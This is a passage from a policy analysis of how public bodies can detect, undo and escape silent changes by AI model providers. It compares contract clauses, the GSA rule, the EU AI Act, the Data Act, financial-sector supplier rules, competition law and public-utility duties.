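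The contractor has seven days to give notice of changes that make the model materially more biased, less truthful or less safe. In a week, provider A's models decide about 15,300 of the invented ministry's claims. If a change made them wrongly refuse two more claims in every hundred, about 300 people could lose their benefits before the notice arrived. The 30 days for other changes are also too short for a ministry that needs four months to test a new version, unless it can keep using the old one in the meantime.

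These rules probably wouldn't have revealed a silent prompt change. An edit that shifts which borderline requests the model refuses doesn't replace the model, so a contractor could argue that the edit requires no advance notice. The seven-day rule would apply if the edit clearly increased bias, but it would depend on a dishonest provider reporting itself. An honest vendor might not know about the edit. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a violation starts only when the contractor has "actual knowledge" of it, so a vendor that never tests the model has less to report than one that does.

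The government's own rights are more useful for detection. It may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and other qualities it chooses, and it may suspend the model at any time. FedScoop reports that the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the problem. With these rights, agencies can act on their own evidence without first proving that the provider broke a promise.

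The clause also gives agencies an audit trail by requiring any system that works in several steps to provide a summary of the steps it records through a documented API. But Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out that the definition of model outputs excludes logs and metadata, so they are not part of the "government data" that agencies own. An agency should therefore state in its order which steps the system must record, and copy the trail to its own storage every day.

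The clause does more to help an agency leave a provider. Contractors must support the export of government data in open or standard formats and may not impose restrictions that seriously hinder a move to another service. When the contract ends, however, they must delete the data and everything they built specifically for the government, including custom-trained weights and search indexes, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. A claimant might appeal six months later, when the version of the model used to refuse the claim no longer exists. Well before the contract ends, the agency should order the contractor to hand over or keep this material.

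If the government ends a contract because the contractor broke it, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is limited to 25 per cent of the affected order, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. The cost of reopening wrong decisions may not count as a decommissioning cost, so an agency needs a separate contract term to cover it.

### What providers accept and what they resist

Providers already accept some of the seven clauses in a weak form. They offer dated model versions, though they set the retirement dates themselves. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, and xAI and Anthropic publish system prompts, but a public promise doesn't entitle a particular customer to compensation. Anthropic goes furthest for one customer, the Pentagon, by giving it a copy of the model that Anthropic can't change.

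GSA's drafts show which terms sellers fought. The first, published in March 2026, would have given agencies access to the old and new models at the same time, which a ministry needs to compare them. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reports that the draft would also have prohibited contractors from refusing to produce an output because of their own discretionary policies. A week before the draft appeared, the president had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over limits of this kind. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that by June, GSA had dropped its demand for a licence covering "any lawful Government purpose".

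The June draft would also have prohibited contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, system prompts or other settings. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies with major objections to the draft, including to its "unbiased AI principles". The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective. The sellers' objection was reasonable, because nobody can guarantee that a model is free of ideology and an agency could have used the rule to punish answers it disliked. But the change removed the draft's explicit mention of system prompts. A narrower rule against secret instructions that favour the provider would have avoided most of the argument about ideology.

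PSC, a trade association for government contractors, also objected to the paperwork. It asked for a phased start and called the requirement to pass contract terms down to makers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). A company that puts its weights on a public website usually has no contract with the vendor that downloads them, so the vendor can't impose new duties on it. The final clause doesn't require vendors to pass down its foreign-control rules for fully open models, but it does for open-weight ones. This exemption is sensible because outsiders can examine a fully open model's training data.

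Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely agreed, and contractors have to pass the final clause on only to subcontractors that handle government data. This works for privacy but doesn't fully protect against capture. If a cloud company runs a copy of provider A's model on its own servers, provider A may never see a benefit claim, so the clause may not cover it even though it chose what the model learned. A public body worried about capture needs promises from the company that trained the model as well as from the one that handles the data.

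### Rules for agencies and for providers

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on how federal agencies should buy and use AI. M-25-22 directed agencies to include certain terms in AI contracts and is the basis for GSA's clause, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout Of AI Procurement Terms And Conditions* (2026). M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI with a high impact on people before they use it and to monitor it afterwards. This monitoring could reveal a silent prompt change if the agency checks enough decisions. Both memoranda bind agencies, so a provider has duties only once an agency writes them into a contract.

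The European Union's AI Act binds providers directly. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and tell the companies that build on them what the models can and can't do. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding documents, testing a model itself, and ordering a provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules don't require a provider to tell a benefits office that it has edited a prompt. The Commission could investigate such an edit, but someone would first have to give it a reason to.

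The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to what a benefits office needs. They cover AI that assesses whether people qualify for essential public benefits, and they require automatic logs, human oversight and continued monitoring by the supplier. A system must be reassessed if it is substantially modified in a way the original assessment didn't cover, and a prompt edit that skewed decisions might count as such a modification. However, the supplier normally carries out the assessment itself. The office must keep logs for at least six months, but only those it controls, so its contract has to give it control of them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

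The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, helps customers leave cloud services, which probably include most hosted agent platforms. As adopted, it requires a customer to give at most two months' notice of a move. The old provider must then help with the move and keep the service running during a transition of up to 30 days, which the customer may extend once for as long as it considers appropriate. Switching charges end in January 2027. The hypothetical ministry could use the extension to cover its nine months. The Act gives customers less protection when the provider wants to end the relationship, because these rights start with the customer's decision to leave. They also don't cover the provider's own trade secrets, so the ministry couldn't demand the model's weights.

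Rules that make the user of an AI system responsible can miss the company that caused the harm. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use the models, while users know the purpose but may never learn of the weaknesses. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or fail to notice it, or the risk may arise only when its software is combined with another supplier's. The paper proposes keeping the user primarily responsible but giving each company in the supply chain duties that match its knowledge and control. Microsoft funded the work, though the proposal would put more duties on companies like Microsoft.

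In the United States, AI companies have promised more than the law requires. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a provider that secretly changed a prompt would face embarrassment but no penalty under it. A public body can make such a promise binding by copying its text into a contract. In California, the bill AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state, and SB 813 centres on state-approved private organisations that certify AI. Either could make an audit more credible, but an auditor who visits once a year would still miss a change that lasts a week.

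Lawyers should also define the product by what it does. According to The Legal 500, an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A contract that covers "software that generates text or takes actions from written instructions" would still apply if the government changed the term again.

### Borrowing from the rules for banks

Financial regulators have dealt with powerful suppliers for longer than most public bodies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. When an outside supplier supports a critical function, the contract must give the firm the right to inspect and audit the supplier, and a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. The law requires these two of the seven clauses above, so a small bank doesn't have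 to negotiate for them. A government could require the same clauses in the contracts of its smaller councils and courts.

European supervisors can also designate a supplier as critical for the whole sector, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using it. Such an order is credible only if the firms can switch to another supplier. Britain's regime for critical third parties follows similar reasoning, and its regulators published their joint rules in November 2024.

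Shelby shows why these rules would probably miss a silent prompt change. One group of rules, including the AI Act, covers accuracy and fairness, while another covers continuity of service. Different departments apply them and rarely share a register. If provider A altered a prompt in March, the team responsible for fairness might still be relying on its January assessment, and the team responsible for continuity would see that every claim had received an answer.

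In a version for government, a central authority could use the weighted register of decisions to designate any provider behind more than, say, 30 per cent of the weighted total, however small the company. The provider would then have to give notice of changes to weights, prompts and filters, let the authority inspect the machines that answer public bodies, and take part in a yearly drill. A large foreign provider might leave a small market rather than comply, so several governments would do better to agree on the rules together.

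### Competition law and public-utility duties

Competition law deals with the conditions that make capture possible, above all the lack of alternatives. Fideres, an economic consultancy, expects businesses to face the same kind of lock-in as public bodies. It also warns that a company strong in one layer, such as cloud computing or office software, may use that strength to favour its own model. For instance, Microsoft's Copilot has live access inside Teams and Office, while rival assistants mostly have read-only access. A ministry that uses Office might choose Copilot for that reason, even if another model made better decisions.

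Fideres argues that existing law already covers such conduct. Some authorities have acted early. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures on Meta over its treatment of rival AI services on WhatsApp. But competition cases are usually slow. The US Department of Justice sued Apple in March 2024 for making it hard for users to leave the iPhone, and a court did not let the case proceed until June 2025. Those fifteen months are longer than the ministry would need to switch providers, and provider A's models could decide a million claims in that time. Interim measures are quicker, so they are the part of competition law most likely to help a public body in a dispute.

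Tougher enforcement may be unnecessary if AI makes switching providers easier. Fideres accepts that models might learn to convert agents and workflows from one system to another, and that open-weight models give customers a way to leave a provider. Competition law also barely addresses a provider that quietly changes its model's decisions without excluding a rival.

Public-utility duties would go further. Electricity and telephone companies in many countries have to serve every customer on fair terms, charge prices that a regulator approves, and follow a set procedure before they disconnect anyone. Similar duties could stop an AI provider from threatening a ministry with a sudden cut-off or singling it out for a higher price. Anyone harmed by a cut-off wouldn't have to prove that the provider had broken competition law.

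The first objection to these rules is their cost. A provider that has to keep every old version running for thirteen months needs chips that it could use for newer models, and it will pass the expense on to its customers. Public bodies might also get improvements later. A large provider can spread the cost of compliance over many customers, but a new one may decide that government work isn't worth it. The rules would then reduce the number of providers and increase dependence on those that remain. Prices are also hard to regulate because a model may be obsolete within months, whereas a kilowatt-hour stays the same from year to year.

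A duty to serve also affects who decides what the model may do. Under a strict version, Anthropic could not have refused the Pentagon its model for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Some people would welcome that, but it would give whoever runs the government access to every leading model for any purpose the law allows, and remove one of the few checks a company can place on a state.

Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they regulate. The provider holds the information, employs most of the specialists and can offer the regulator's staff better-paid jobs. If the regulator uses the provider's own model to read its reports, the provider could also influence how those reports are interpreted. The regulator should therefore use a model from another source for its analysis, hire some testers of its own, and use the findings published by evaluators inside the companies.

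Full utility regulation looks premature while several providers still compete for public work. But the duties to give notice, keep old versions and continue service during an exit are worth imposing now on the providers a government depends on most. These duties don't control prices or require a provider to serve every purpose, and a ministry can write them into its next contract without waiting for a new law.

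### How the instruments compare

The entries under "Detect" refer to a prompt change that the provider doesn't announce.

| Instrument | Who has to comply | Detect | Undo | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with all seven clauses | Vendor and, if the terms reach it, provider | Yes, if staff use the logs and audits | Yes, while the pinned version lasts | Yes |
| GSA clause, from October 2026 | Contractors and subcontractors that handle government data | Only through the agency's own tests | Partly: the agency can suspend the model | Partly: export, but deletion at the end |
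| OMB memoranda, 2025 | US federal agencies | Perhaps, through monitoring | No | Partly, through contract terms |
| AI Act, general-purpose models, enforceable from August 2026 | Providers | Only if the Commission investigates | Perhaps, by order | No |
| AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Suppliers and users | Perhaps, through logs and monitoring | Perhaps, after a new assessment | No |
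| Data Act, from September 2025 | Cloud services in the EU | No | No | Yes, if the customer starts the move |
| EU rules for financial suppliers, from January 2025 | Financial firms and their suppliers | Perhaps, through audits | No | Yes |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers the Treasury designates | Unlikely while the rules focus on outages | No | Little |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Nobody by law | No | No | No |
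| Competition law | Mainly dominant companies | No | No | Sometimes, but slowly |
| Public-utility duties (proposal) | Designated providers | Only with a duty of notice | Only with a duty to keep old versions | Yes |
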